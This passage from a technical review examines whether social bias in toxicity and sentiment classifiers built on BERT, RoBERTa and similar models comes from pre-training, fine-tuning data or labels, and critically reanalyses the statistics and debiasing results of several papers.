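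For each occupation, the researchers took how often a model chose it with a male pronoun and subtracted how often it chose it with a female one. They calculated this difference first from the model's ordinary word predictions and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts, with and without worked examples. Across occupations, the two sets of differences correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. The correlation stayed at 0.92 or higher even when the prompt asked for gender equality or for misogyny.

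One would expect this when the weights are the same, because both measurements use the same sentences and whatever connects "nurse" with "she" in the network affects both. Correlation also ignores the size of a bias. If a prompt halved the difference for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. In Llama 3 70B, a plain prompt reduced the average difference from 22.0 to 9.9 points, and the correlation was still 0.94.

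The models also largely share the stereotypes found in US employment statistics, so two unrelated models would probably show a high correlation too. Comparing one model before prompting with a different model after prompting would be a useful control.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) extended the study and found that correlations can stay high even when weights change. Comparing models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, gave correlations of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. With fixed weights, correlations could be much lower for other groups, as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation on a question-answering task. Prompts that began with reversed stereotypes, such as a claim that most flutists are men, made the gender correlation negative in Llama 3 8B (−0.47 to −0.62). So unchanged weights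 preserve associations, but the prompt can change how the model uses them.

### Language models crossed with fine-tuning data

Another way to separate the two sources of bias is to fine-tune each of several pre-trained models on each of several datasets. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets. They trained each combination with three seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as changing an answer when a question is worded differently.

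Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how distinct the groups were, grouping the models by pre-training scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping. Even 0.104 is low, so models with the same pre-training still differed a lot. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which may have kept the models closer to their pre-trained versions, but fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

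The closest such experiment on BERT concerns sentiment in Bengali. In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) fine-tuned a multilingual BERT and a Bengali model, BanglaBERT, on 19 datasets each. They tested the 38 classifiers on sentences that differed only in the identity they expressed. One classifier scored a sentence about water 0.98 for positive sentiment when it used the word for "water" common in Bangladesh, and 0.11 when it used the word common in India.

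Both the model and the dataset could affect which group got the better scores. Multilingual BERT favored women with four of the datasets and men with most of the others. With two of those four datasets, BanglaBERT favored men instead.

In 37 cases across gender, religion and nationality, both models show a clear bias after training on the same dataset. They favor the same group in 25 cases and opposite groups in 12. About 22 cases would match even if the dataset had no bearing on the direction of the bias, because most of the classifiers favor men, Muslims and Bangladeshis. The 25 matches are therefore weak evidence of an effect of the data. There was apparently only one training run per combination, so chance could also explain some of the 12 opposite results. None of the models had a frozen encoder.

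In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) reduced gender bias in three language models, then used the models both as frozen feature extractors and as fine-tuned classifiers for credit and employment decisions. Fairness improved in most settings, so some of the original bias probably affected those decisions. Ramos and colleagues ran 28 tests of whether bias in CLIP models predicts bias after training on a new task. By contrast, they found few strong correlations, although they trained every model on the same new data.

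### From photographs to toxic comments

The image experiments make it plausible that frozen BERT embeddings keep whatever associations pre-training created, and that fine-tuning weakens these associations most when the new data contradicts them. Civil Comments only partly contradicts them. Most of its comments about gay people are harmless, but they are toxic far more often than the average comment, so a mention of gay people still helps predict toxicity. In the balanced image data, the misleading cue no longer helped prediction. Civil Comments is more like the skewed photographs, where Wang and Russakovsky found that more data made the pre-trained model matter more.

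Toxicity datasets may, however, be large enough for fine-tuning to remove inherited bias. Researchers often fine-tune BERT on hundreds of thousands of comments, while 4,096 photographs were enough to remove the inherited bias for eye bags. But every one of those photographs showed a man or a woman, whereas most comments mention no identity, and some groups, such as heterosexual people, are rarely mentioned. Fine-tuning could therefore overwrite inherited associations for common groups but not for rarely mentioned ones. No experiment on toxicity data has tested this.

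The planted image biases were also unusually direct. Salman and colleagues trained their models to connect a cue with a label, and the old and new tasks were the same in the experiment on faces. BERT's pre-training included no toxicity labels, so whatever it learned about gay people is less directly connected to the new task. Feng, Park and Tsvetkov (2023) studied a case closer to BERT's. They traced political opinions from training text into language models, and from there into biased predictions in hate speech detection.

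A classifier's sensitivity to identity words is only one possible source of accuracy gaps between groups. A planted association with the word "Muslim" would mainly affect how the classifier reacts to that word. It could not easily explain why rates of missed abuse differed between groups in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, because those differences seemed to depend little on the identity words.

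## Changing the pre-trained model before fine-tuning

If toxicity classifiers inherit their group gaps from pre-training, developers could correct an encoder once and improve every classifier built on it. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) calls this idea the bias transfer hypothesis and tests it on toxic comments. In its strong form, the stereotypes a model learns in pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. The weak form requires only that the pre-trained model determines most of the harm after fine-tuning. Both forms suggest that changing the bias in the pre-trained model should change the bias in the fine-tuned one, and that the pre-trained model's bias should matter more than the fine-tuning data. Neither form covers the possibility that pre-training is one cause among several.

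Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on just under 130,000 Wikipedia Talk comments, the data in which Dixon and colleagues had found the skew for "gay", and measured bias for 50 identity terms. To measure upstream bias, they had the pre-trained model fill in the blank in short sentences about people with each identity. A separate classifier rated how negative the 20 most likely words were, and the average rating was the term's upstream bias. Downstream bias was the false positive rate for comments containing the term, divided by the overall false positive rate.

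### Noise, random weights and projection

They changed the model in three ways before fine-tuning it. One was to add random noise to the embedding matrix, which holds the input vector for every token. Another was to replace all the weights with random ones, which removes pre-training altogether. The third, SentDebias, finds directions v₁ to vₖ that capture the difference between groups and subtracts part of each word's vector h along them:

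h′ = h − γ Σⱼ (h·vⱼ) vⱼ

At γ = 1, the group component disappears. The table shows results on the Wikipedia comments for the first two changes. The correlations are between each term's bias in the changed model and its bias in the original.

| Change before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Correlation of upstream bias | Correlation of downstream bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | | |
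| Uniform noise | 93.1% | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.4% | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 67.4% | −0.21 | 0.64 |

The model with random weights could learn about identity terms only from the Wikipedia comments, yet it tended to produce false positives on the same terms as the pre-trained model. So the comments alone can produce much of this pattern of errors. Steed and colleagues conclude that changing the pre-trained model has little effect on bias after fine-tuning.

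The same table also supports a less sweeping conclusion, because changes that altered upstream bias more also altered downstream bias more. A correlation of 0.64 means the two patterns share only about 41% of their variation. But accuracy fell along with both correlations, so a worse classifier may explain some of the difference.

The classifier without pre-training was very bad, with an average accuracy of 67.4%. If 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in Dixon and colleagues' test set, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 90.4% accurate, and this one must have flagged at least a quarter of harmless comments on average. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps three of the ten training runs failed and flagged everything, while the other seven were about 92% accurate, which would produce the same average.

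Such a high false positive rate also limits how large the measured bias can be. When the overall rate is 25%, no term can have more than four times that rate. In the pre-trained model the overall rate was at most 6.3%, so a term could reach about 16 times the overall rate. Removing pre-training modestly reduced the median bias, and this ceiling may account for part of the reduction. The bias for "gay" did not fall and may have risen.

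Uniform noise allows a fairer comparison because it barely affected accuracy. However, it changed only the input vectors and left the pre-trained weights of the 12 layers above them intact. The upstream correlation of 0.56 suggests that much of the original bias survived.

For SentDebias, Steed and colleagues report results only on their second task, identifying occupations from online biographies. They raised γ as high as 50, which reverses the group component and makes it 49 times as large. Even at γ = 50, the pattern of downstream bias correlated at 0.96 with the original, and the classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when their biographies used "he" as when they used "she".

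A likely reason is that full fine-tuning can rebuild a removed direction whenever that direction helps predict the labels. A frozen encoder can't do that, so correcting BERT in advance might matter more for classifiers built on frozen embeddings. None of these experiments froze the encoder.

### Comparing upstream bias with the training data

In the unmodified model, upstream and downstream bias correlated at 0.59 across the identity terms. Steed and colleagues attribute this largely to a common cause, since web text and Wikipedia comments contain many of the same prejudices. They tested the explanation with a regression, which in simplified form is

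log(downstream biasᵢ) = β₀ + β₁ Uᵢₛ + β₂ πᵢ + controls

Here Uᵢₛ is the upstream bias of term i in template sentence s, and πᵢ is the share of the term's mentions in the fine-tuning data that are toxic. The controls include how common the term is. β₁ estimates how downstream bias varies with upstream bias among terms with the same toxic share, and β₂ estimates how it varies with toxic share among terms with the same upstream bias.

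According to the paper, a rise of 0.1 in negative sentiment, about one standard deviation, goes with a 3.7% higher false positive rate. A rise of 10 percentage points in the toxic share goes with a rate 6.3% higher. These figures come from a regression that pools many modified models, and the coefficients differ a lot between versions:

| Models in the regression | Upstream bias (β₁) | Toxic share (β₂) |
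|---|---|---|
| Unmodified RoBERTa | 0.591 | 0.650 |
| Noise added | 0.255 | 0.556 |
| Identity mentions removed from training data | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| All pre-trained models pooled | 0.376 | 0.626 |
| Random weights | 0.029 | 0.425 |

For the unmodified model, the version developers would use, the two effects are nearly equal, at 5.9% and 6.5%. Including the models with added noise lowers the pooled upstream coefficient. Noise probably distorts the word predictions on which the upstream measure depends, and a distorted measure gets a smaller coefficient even if the real influence is the same.

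The importance of each source depends on how much it varies between terms as well as on its coefficient, so similar coefficients don't make the two equally important. The toxic share probably varies by far more than 10 points, since over half of the comments containing "gay" seem to be toxic. Adding the toxic share to a regression with only upstream bias raised the explained variation from 7% to 29%, so the fine-tuning data seems to matter more. But the paper claims that fine-tuning explains most downstream bias, and 29% is well short of that.

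The regression also gives little support for a common cause. If the toxic share explained the correlation between upstream and downstream bias, controlling for it should shrink β₁. On the Wikipedia comments, β₁ went from 0.569 to 0.568. With another upstream measure, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to an identity term in toxic and harmless sentences, the coefficient fell from 0.399 to 0.292, but with a standard error of almost 0.2. Upstream bias therefore seems to contain some information that the toxic share does not. This could be bias inherited from pre-training or something else in the comments, such as which insults appear near a term.

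All of this relies on template sentences, and researchers disagree about how well they measure bias. Sivakumar and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the choice of templates and words affects whether upstream and downstream bias appear related. Single templates can also be noisy, as the Wikipedia results show. The correlation of 0.59 across terms corresponds to 35% of the variation, five times the share explained by the regression that treats each template separately. That regression also counts each term's single downstream value seven times, once per template, which makes its standard errors too small.

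### Removing identity mentions with and without pre-training

Steed and colleagues also removed comments containing identity terms from the fine-tuning data, and did so both with and without pre-training. This comes closest to separating the two sources. The table shows how strongly each version's pattern of downstream bias correlates with that of the unmodified model:

| Comments removed from the fine-tuning data | With pre-training | Without pre-training |
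|---|---|---|
| None | (the reference) | 0.64 |
| Toxic comments with identity terms | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| All comments with identity terms | 0.93 | 0.09 |

Either source alone is enough to produce a similar pattern, which disappears only when both are removed. Removing one therefore changes little, even if it has a strong effect on its own. So the small effect of using random weights is weak evidence that pre-training doesn't matter.

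The 0.93 is the paper's best evidence for bias transfer. A pre-trained RoBERTa fine-tuned without any comments containing "gay" still has much the same bias. Steed and colleagues suspect that web text often uses the word as an insult, so pre-training places it close to other insults. When the model learns during fine-tuning that insults are toxic, it would then treat nearby words as toxic too. Without pre-training, a term that never occurs in the comments has only a random vector, which gives the model no basis for classifying it as toxic.

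In the slides for their conference talk, Steed and colleagues accordingly say that the pre-trained model "does confer some prejudice". So their results count against the strong form of the hypothesis and leave the modest one intact. (The paper also states that removing 10% of a term's mentions goes with a 7.2% lower false positive rate in pre-trained models, but the coefficient in its regression table has the opposite sign.)

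### The printed false positive formula

The paper's formula for downstream bias doesn't match its description. With T for the human label, T̂ for the prediction and 1 for toxic, it reads

P(T̂ = 0 | term i, T = 1) / P(T̂ = 0 | T = 1)

This measures how often the classifier labels toxic comments about a group as harmless, relative to how often it does so for all toxic comments. It is a miss rate, although the paper calls it a false positive rate.

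The formula is probably a misprint. The slides describe the measure as high when the classifier wrongly censors an identity more often than the norm, and give "gay" as an example. The regression also suggests a misprint, because the coefficient on the toxic share is positive. A classifier that mostly sees a term in toxic comments should flag that term more readily, which means more false positives and fewer misses. The formula can't be checked against the code, because Steed and colleagues were not allowed to release the part that measured bias.

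If the measure is the false positive rate, the experiments don't show how pre-training affects missed abuse. That is a serious omission, because in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* the religious groups differed far more in missed abuse than in false positives after fine-tuning.

### A correction that survives fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues report what looks like the opposite result. In their two-stage experiments on Gab and Stormfront, the fairness correction applied only to the first round of fine-tuning, which minimised

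L + α Σ φ(w, x)²

where L is the ordinary loss and φ(w, x) is how much the prediction for text x changes when the identity word w is removed.

The table shows the false positive gap on template sentences after the second stage. It includes models that went through the same first stage without the correction, so readers can separate the correction's effect from that of extra training on hate speech.

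| First dataset → second dataset | No first stage | First stage, no correction | First stage, corrected | Corrected directly on the second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, first half → second half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront, first half → second half | 11.0 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The correction clearly carried over between the two halves of the Gab data. Between different datasets, most of the improvement came from the extra training, which alone reduced the gap from 20.0 to 14.0 on Gab and from 11.5 to 8.3 on Stormfront. The correction reduced the gaps by a further 1.8 and 1.4, only about 1.3 standard errors each. The news sentences provide better evidence, since the correction lowered the share that the Stormfront model wrongly flagged from 23.0% to 18.8%, a difference of more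 than six standard errors.

This approach didn't always work. A correction for tweets in African American English didn't carry over between two halves of the same dataset, although it did carry over to a different one. Training the first stage on Stormfront and tweets together, with separate corrections for identity words and dialect, mostly failed to reduce the identity gap on Gab. On the template sentences, correcting the model directly on the second dataset always worked much better than correcting it in the first stage.

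To find out why the effect lasts, Jin and colleagues tracked the influence of identity words during the second round of fine-tuning. In the corrected model, this influence started small and stayed small. Its gradient, which measures how much changes to the encoder's weights would alter it, was also small. The model could therefore fit the new labels without relying much more on identity words.

This helps reconcile the two papers. Jin and colleagues corrected the encoder while training it to detect hate speech, so it learned to do the task with less reliance on identity words. Fine-tuning on the second dataset changed this little because the labels were similar. Noise and projection don't train the encoder to do the task this way, so fine-tuning on skewed comments can quickly make it rely on identity words again. Steed and colleagues also see the results as compatible, since the successful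 correction was itself a stage of fine-tuning.

The papers also measure different things. Jin and colleagues measure the size of the bias, while the correlations from Steed and colleagues, like those for prompted models, show only whether the same terms remain the most affected.

### Upstream and downstream bias across nineteen models

The correlation of 0.59 in RoBERTa is across identity terms within one model, but a developer choosing between models needs to know whether the one with less upstream bias will make a fairer classifier. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* with 19 pre-trained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

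One of their upstream measures compares how close words for a group lie to pleasant and unpleasant words in the embedding space. They fine-tuned each model on Civil Comments and HateXplain and calculated false positive rates by group. They then took the variance across groups of both the upstream measure and the false positive rate, and correlated the two variances across models.

Pleasantness isn't the same as toxicity, so they repeated the test with 20 words typical of toxic comments, such as "idiot" and "pathetic", and 20 typical of harmless ones, such as "thank" and "respect":

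| Classifier's dataset | Words in the upstream measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Pleasant and unpleasant | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| Civil Comments | Toxic and harmless | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| HateXplain | Pleasant and unpleasant | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| HateXplain | Toxic and harmless | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

All six correlations rose when both measures concerned toxicity, so mismatched measures explain part of the weak relationship. A second upstream measure, based on template sentences, gave correlations from −0.37 to 0.26 on Civil Comments. On HateXplain, the correlation was 0.73 for race but −0.38 for religion. A low upstream score is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will make a fair toxicity classifier.

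Upstream bias may still have an effect. With 19 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to differ significantly from zero, and a measured correlation of 0.42 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. Baldini and colleagues found that fairness gaps vary between random seeds, and such noise weakens any correlation. Taking the variance also discards the direction of the bias. A model would count as consistently biased if it associated Muslims with unpleasant words upstream and made more false positives on comments about Christians downstream.

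### Later tests with BERT and with frozen word vectors

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the RoBERTa study with BERT-base, using 25 identity terms and five runs without pre-training. Their results mostly agree with the original ones. Changing the model before fine-tuning had little effect on downstream bias, and removing identity mentions from the Wikipedia comments seemed to help only when the model had not been pre-trained. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to RoBERTa. But the paper repeats the faulty formula and presents its results mainly as charts, so the doubts about measurement remain.

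Baksi and colleagues removed from biographies 75 words whose BERT embeddings were close to "he" or "she". The gap between men and women then shrank for every occupation in the pre-trained model. They didn't try this on toxic comments, where it would probably be harder. If pre-training puts "gay" close to insults, removing the words near "gay" would also remove insults, which a classifier needs to detect toxicity.

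Corrections to the pre-trained model should be most likely to work when the encoder is frozen, because training can't undo them. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a similar setup in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, using Word2Vec, FastText and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single vector whatever its context. They reduced the group component in the vectors, froze them, and trained a recurrent network on top. The groups are defined by who wrote the posts in one dataset and by who was the target of offensive posts in another, so the results don't directly measure gaps between comments that mention different identities.

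The corrections had no consistent effect. Eighteen tests measured whether debiasing changed how often the classifier missed offensive posts about women, Black people or Asian people. Two gave significant results, and in both the classifier missed more posts about women after debiasing. Chance alone would produce about one significant result. So freezing the input doesn't guarantee that a correction carries over to the finished classifier, because the network above the vectors is still trainable and can learn group associations from the labels or from other words.

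Whether a correction had worked upstream also depended on the measure. One method made neutral words in Word2Vec less associated with either gender, raising the score for neutrality from 0.813 to 0.896, where 1 is ideal. But it also strengthened stereotyped analogies such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", raising that score from 0.147 to 0.212, where 0 is ideal. Across all versions of the vectors, better upstream scores were associated with fewer missed posts about minority targets relative to the reference groups. But there were only nine versions for gender and nine for race, so this relationship is much less certain than the reported p-values imply.

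All these corrections start from a model that has already been pre-trained. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) instead changed the text before training a small language model. About 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly worsened its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce bias as much. Having another language model rewrite the toxic sentences had surprisingly little effect.

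Fine-tuning both versions of such a model on toxicity data would test the bias transfer hypothesis more cleanly than using random weights does, because both versions would have learned English about equally well. The comparison should include missed abuse as well as false positives, since a model that has rarely seen insults may be worse at recognising them.

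## Changing the fine-tuning data and its labels

Steed and colleagues found that removing comments that mention identity groups hardly changed the false positives of a pre-trained RoBERTa. In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) instead kept those comments and added more, to make the data on different groups more alike. They took 400,000 comments from Civil Comments that human raters had labeled for identity, and fully fine-tuned BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and ALBERT-base on 40% of them. They compared comments about women with comments about men, Black and Asian people with white people, and Muslims and Jews with Christians.

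They look at three possible sources of unfairness:

- Representation bias is their name for upstream bias.
- Selection bias is a difference between groups in the share of training comments that are toxic. It was 7.7 percentage points for religion, 5.3 for race and 2.7 for gender. (An earlier version of the paper calls this sample bias.)
- Overamplification bias arises when training exaggerates small differences in the contexts where groups appear. If "Muslim" often occurs near "terrorism", even in harmless comments, a classifier may come to treat "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity.

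### Balancing toxic shares and swapping identity words

To reduce selection bias, Elsafoury and colleagues created more toxic comments for each group by replacing some words in existing ones with likely alternatives. This raised the share of toxic comments to about half for every group.

To reduce overamplification bias, they swapped identity words. For each comment about Black people, they added a version about white people and one about Asian people, with the same toxicity label. They did the same for religion, and for gender they used a tool that also changes pronouns. Afterwards, all groups within a category appeared in the same contexts and had the same share of toxic comments, 10% for gender and religion and 20% for race. Equalizing the shares also removes selection bias, so any improvement could come from either the matched contexts or the equal shares.

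These are the gaps for BERT, as absolute differences in rates or in AUC:

| Gap | Original data | Toxic shares balanced | Identity words swapped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion, true positives | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Religion, false positives | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Religion, AUC | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Race, true positives | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
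| Race, false positives | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Race, AUC | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Gender, true positives | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Gender, false positives | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Gender, AUC | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| *Overall AUC* | 0.830 | 0.817 | 0.837 | 0.810 |

(The paper prints 0.090 for the original false positive gap for gender. This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.009, because another of its tables gives 0.008 and its correlations only work with the smaller number.)

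Swapping helped most with religion. BERT's true positive gap fell from 0.063 to 0.011, and its AUC gap fell from 0.012 to 0.001. The true positive gap also fell from 0.109 to 0.011 in ALBERT and from 0.160 to 0.003 in RoBERTa, so BERT's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

For race, BERT's AUC gap fell from 0.026 to 0.003, but its true positive gap rose from 0.002 to 0.019. Swapping made BERT catch abuse more evenly across religions but less evenly across races. Race was the exception in RoBERTa too, where the true positive gap rose from 0.011 to 0.038 and the false positive gap from 0.003 to 0.018. Across all models, groups and measures, swapping reduced 23 of 27 gaps and increased three, all for race.

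BERT's gap rose by only 1.7 points, though, and Baldini and colleagues found that a single model's gap can vary by up to 5 points between random seeds. Elsafoury and colleagues report only one result per version. Their original gap of 0.002 may also be misleadingly small, because they average the rates for Black and Asian people before comparing them with the rate for white people. If a classifier catches more abuse of Black people and less abuse of Asian people, the two differences can cancel out. Something similar happened after they balanced the shares of toxic comments, when true and false positive rates rose for comments about Black and white people and fell for comments about Asian people.

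Balancing the shares of toxic comments alone worked less well. Most AUC gaps shrank, but overall AUC fell in all three models, and BERT's false positive gap for religion more than doubled. The models flagged more harmless comments, as did heads retrained on balanced data. Combining both changes gave BERT the smallest gaps in error rates but also the lowest overall AUC.

### Whether a comment keeps its label after a swap

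Swapping identity words relies on toxic comments staying toxic, and harmless ones staying harmless, when the group changes. Earlier researchers doubted this, so they swapped words only in harmless comments. Some abuse depends on which group it targets, so the same sentence about another group may be harmless or make no sense.

Elsafoury and colleagues swapped words in toxic comments too. They argue that toxic and harmless comments about a group contain much the same common nouns and adjectives, so stereotypes are no more likely in the toxic ones. But a list of ten frequent words is a weak test of this claim. The list for white people includes "supremacists", so replacing "white" with "Asian" would produce comments about Asian supremacists.

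*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* swapped 85 identity terms in Dutch posts and found similar problems. One method turned "speak Dutch" into the equivalent of "speak Latina". The paper fine-tuned BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on four sets of swapped posts. Average fairness improved over the baseline, and the model recognised more of the acceptable posts (81% to 84%, up from 72%) but fewer of the offensive ones (80% or 81%, down from 91%).

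A newer approach, from *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026), takes comments that a classifier got wrong and adds generated comments that mention the same identity but have the opposite label. On Jigsaw data, this gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The method had more to correct for comments that mention Black people, where the starting gap was large, than for comments that mention men, where it was small.

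### Debiasing BERT before and after fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, Elsafoury and colleagues also applied SentDebias, the projection method that Steed and colleagues had used. Of the nine combinations of model and attribute, only religion in RoBERTa improved on all three measures. In BERT, removing religious bias this way widened all three religion gaps, with the true positive gap rising from 0.063 to 0.084. Adding SentDebias to both data changes produced much the same pattern as the data changes alone.

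Applying the projection to the finished classifiers shrank most gaps almost to zero, but AUC dropped to between 0.42 and 0.56, about the level of guessing. Most of these classifiers flagged nearly everything or nearly nothing, so their results could differ little between groups.

Elsafoury and colleagues conclude from this and from correlations that overamplification bias matters most. The debiasing results support a weaker version of that conclusion, since changing the data helped more than changing the pre-trained model. The correlations add very little, because each uses only three points (gender, race and religion) and so has to reach about 0.997 to be statistically significant. In ALBERT, the false positive gap's correlations with overamplification bias (0.988) and selection bias (0.984) were both below that threshold.

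Even if the correlations were significant, they couldn't separate selection bias from overamplification bias. Elsafoury and colleagues measure overamplification bias as the difference in the number of comments about each group, ignoring context. Across the three attributes, this measure correlates with selection bias at more than 0.999. The results also differ by model. In BERT, neither bias correlated with the false positive gap, while one measure of upstream bias correlated at 0.82 with the true positive gap and at −0.54 with the false positive gap.

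### The same classifiers on a balanced test set

All the gaps in the table were measured on a test set in which about 60% of the comments are artificial. The original set had about 21,000 comments that each mention a single group, and the share of toxic comments differed a lot between groups. For instance, 5% of the comments about Christians were toxic, compared with 16% of those about Muslims. Elsafoury and colleagues swapped identity words in these comments too, which expanded the set to 55,476 comments and made the toxic share equal for all groups within each category.

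Nineteen of the 27 gaps were smaller on the balanced set, although the classifiers were the same. Some gaps changed enough to reverse the ranking of the attributes. For example, RoBERTa's true positive gap was 12.7 points for race and 3.0 for religion on the original comments, but 1.1 for race and 16.0 for religion on the balanced set.

Sampling error could be part of the reason, since few of the original comments about Christians were toxic. But the two test sets also measure different things. Every group appears in the same comments in the balanced set, so a gap can only come from how the classifier handles the identity words. In the original set, a gap can also arise because people insult Muslims and Christians in different ways, and some insults are harder to detect. Testing whether BERT has learned to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity requires the balanced set, but the original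 set is closer to what users of a website experience.

Elsafoury and colleagues used the balanced set for all their later experiments, so they trained and tested the corrected models on comments made by the same swapping procedure. A model that has learned to ignore the swapped words will do well on that test even if it still misses more abuse of one religious group in real comments. BERT showed this pattern in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, where swapping identity words barely changed its predictions. Also scoring the corrected models on the original test set would show whether swapping narrows such differences.

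Another of their measures, the average change in BERT's score when a comment's identity words change, can understate the effect of those words because it averages the changes before taking the absolute value. Increases for some comments then cancel decreases for others. For Muslims and Christians, the average change was only 0.001 before any correction, despite the 6.3-point true positive gap for religion.

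### One base model and nineteen datasets

In a Bengali sentiment study, Das and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT on 19 datasets and tested it on the same sentences each time, so the results give an idea of how much the choice of dataset matters. By average score, the model favored women after fine-tuning on five of the datasets, men on twelve, and neither on the other two.

Besides chance, the choice of measure can affect the direction of the gap. With one dataset, the classifier gave sentences about women higher scores on average, but in seven of ten test splits it labeled a larger share of the sentences about men as positive.

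Das and colleagues also asked whether the classifiers favored the dataset developers' own groups. Most of the developers who answered were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi, but the researchers found no significant relationship for gender, religion or nationality. They had answers for only 12 datasets, so they could have missed a real one. The datasets' texts come from sources as different as news sites and online shops, and their labels differ too, so the study can't show whether the texts or the labels change the direction of the bias.

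### Learning from biased toxicity labels

Labels can cause unfairness even if every group appears in the same contexts. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that every example has an unbiased label but that people record a distorted version of it. The simplest model of this distortion, from *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), changes positive labels to negative with a fixed probability for only one group, as when a biased manager gives good applicants from one group low scores. In toxicity data, raters could err in either direction, by flagging harmless comments about a group or by overlooking abuse of it.

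Elsafoury and colleagues did not study labels because Civil Comments contains no information about its raters. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by creating a second, worse set of labels. They briefly trained nine BERT models on human labels and averaged the models' scores to label 878,620 other comments. Another 46,232 comments kept their human labels. The artificial labels agreed with the human ones about 95% of the time but had larger biases between identity groups.

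They then fully fine-tuned BERT in several ways. The two simplest versions used either the human labels alone or both kinds of label mixed without distinction. A third version had a separate classification head for each kind of label, and a fourth received the kind of label as an extra input. Finally, they took the models trained on both kinds and trained them further on human labels alone.

This last step gave the best overall AUC, about 94.9%, compared with 94.2% to 94.3% for the simplest methods. But the model trained without the artificial labels was the least likely to score a harmless comment about an identity group above another harmless comment. Adding more data of lower quality therefore improved accuracy without making BERT less biased.

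But the versions differed by only half a percentage point in this respect, so most of the tendency must come from something they share. The human labels are one candidate, since Nanda and colleagues claim only that they are less biased. The pre-trained model is another. Harmless comments about identity groups may also really be closer to the borderline on average, since a comment counts as harmless even if a few of its raters voted it toxic.

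### Three groups of raters for the same comments

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of US raters label the same 25,500 comments selected from Civil Comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. A third of the comments were about African Americans and a third were about LGBTQ people. Each comment got five ratings from each pool.

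On average, the rater pools differed little. The control raters' odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ raters and did not differ significantly from those of the African American raters. Differences were larger for threats, where the control raters' odds were 0.820 times those of the LGBTQ raters and 0.714 times those of the African American raters.

The averages don't show that the pools disagreed in both directions. For about 12% of the comments, a specialised pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. One comment was a sarcastic remark that someone wasn't "brown enough" to be called a terrorist. All five control raters considered it toxic, but none of the African American raters did. The reverse happened with a comment complaining that a news story had left out the race of a Black killer and his white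 victims.

With only five ratings per pool, however, some large disagreements could arise by chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two random groups of five raters would differ by a point or more over 10% of the time. Goyal and colleagues found that 71% of the comments with large disagreements mention an identity, compared with about half of those with no disagreement. Rater identity may explain this difference, but comments about identity may also just be harder to judge. Comparing two random halves of the same pool would help to separate these explanations.

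They then trained one BERT model on each pool's labels and tested all three on other data:

| AUC on | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of hate speech test cases | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The classifiers' ranking on HateCheck is reversed on Civil Comments, so which raters' labels train the best classifier depends on who labeled the test set. Perspective, which had far more training data, reached 0.974 on Civil Comments but only 0.664 on HateCheck.

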